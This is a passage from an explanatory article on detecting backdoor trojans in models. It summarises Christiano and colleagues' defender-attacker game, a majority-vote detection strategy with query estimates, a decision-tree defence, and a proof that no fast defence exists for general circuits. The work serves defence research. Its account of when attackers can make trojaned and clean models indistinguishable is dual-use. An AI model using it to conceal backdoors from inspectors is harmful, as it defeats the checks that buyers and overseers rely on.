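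Rare trojans are harder to find by searching but easier to recognise when an input triggers them. A rare trojan barely affects the function's outputs on random inputs, so the defender can use those outputs to predict what the original function would output on a suspicious input. The defender makes many such predictions from separate samples and takes a majority vote. If the result differs from the function's actual output, the input probably triggers the trojan.

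This strategy uses only the function's outputs, even though the game gives the defender white-box access. A black-box inspector could therefore use it too, given a supply of ordinary inputs and a known class of functions. With d = 100 and ε = one in a million, the proof requires about 200,000 queries per prediction. About 2,000 predictions, or 400 million queries in total, would give the defender a success rate above 99.8%. With ε = one in a thousand, the proof gives no useful guarantee.

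The strategy resembles training a copy of the suspect model from its answers, which removed six of the seven trojans in tests by Chen, Shao and colleagues. A copy could probably also expose a signature trojan when someone triggers it, because the copy would not have learned the signature check and would disagree with the original. The two would also disagree on some clean inputs, which would cause false alarms.

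Christiano and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose the original function after seeing the trigger, they could make the clean and trojaned cases look identical. The assumption fits an attacker who must alter a loan classifier for whichever customer pays them. It fits less well when the trigger is a Post-it note on a stop sign, because the attacker chose the note and ordinary stop signs do not have one.

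The general strategy is also too slow to use, since its running time grows exponentially. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for every class of functions that an algorithm can learn quickly from examples. For decision trees, they found a defence that is faster than learning. It requires seeing inside the tree, because it counts the yes/no tests an input goes through before reaching an answer. If inputs are spread evenly, only about one in a billion follows any given path of 30 tests, so an input that does is suspicious.

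Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which includes most practical computer programs with fixed-length inputs. The proof assumes one-way functions and a method of scrambling programs called indistinguishability obfuscation. Even with the complete program and the triggered input, an efficient defender would do almost no better than guessing. The program in the proof computes a function that looks random, so its answers to other inputs do not help the defender predict the original answer to the triggered input. A useful classifier has patterns that someone learned from data, so a defender with enough data and computing power could probably learn them too. But many buyers choose a finished model because they lack these resources.
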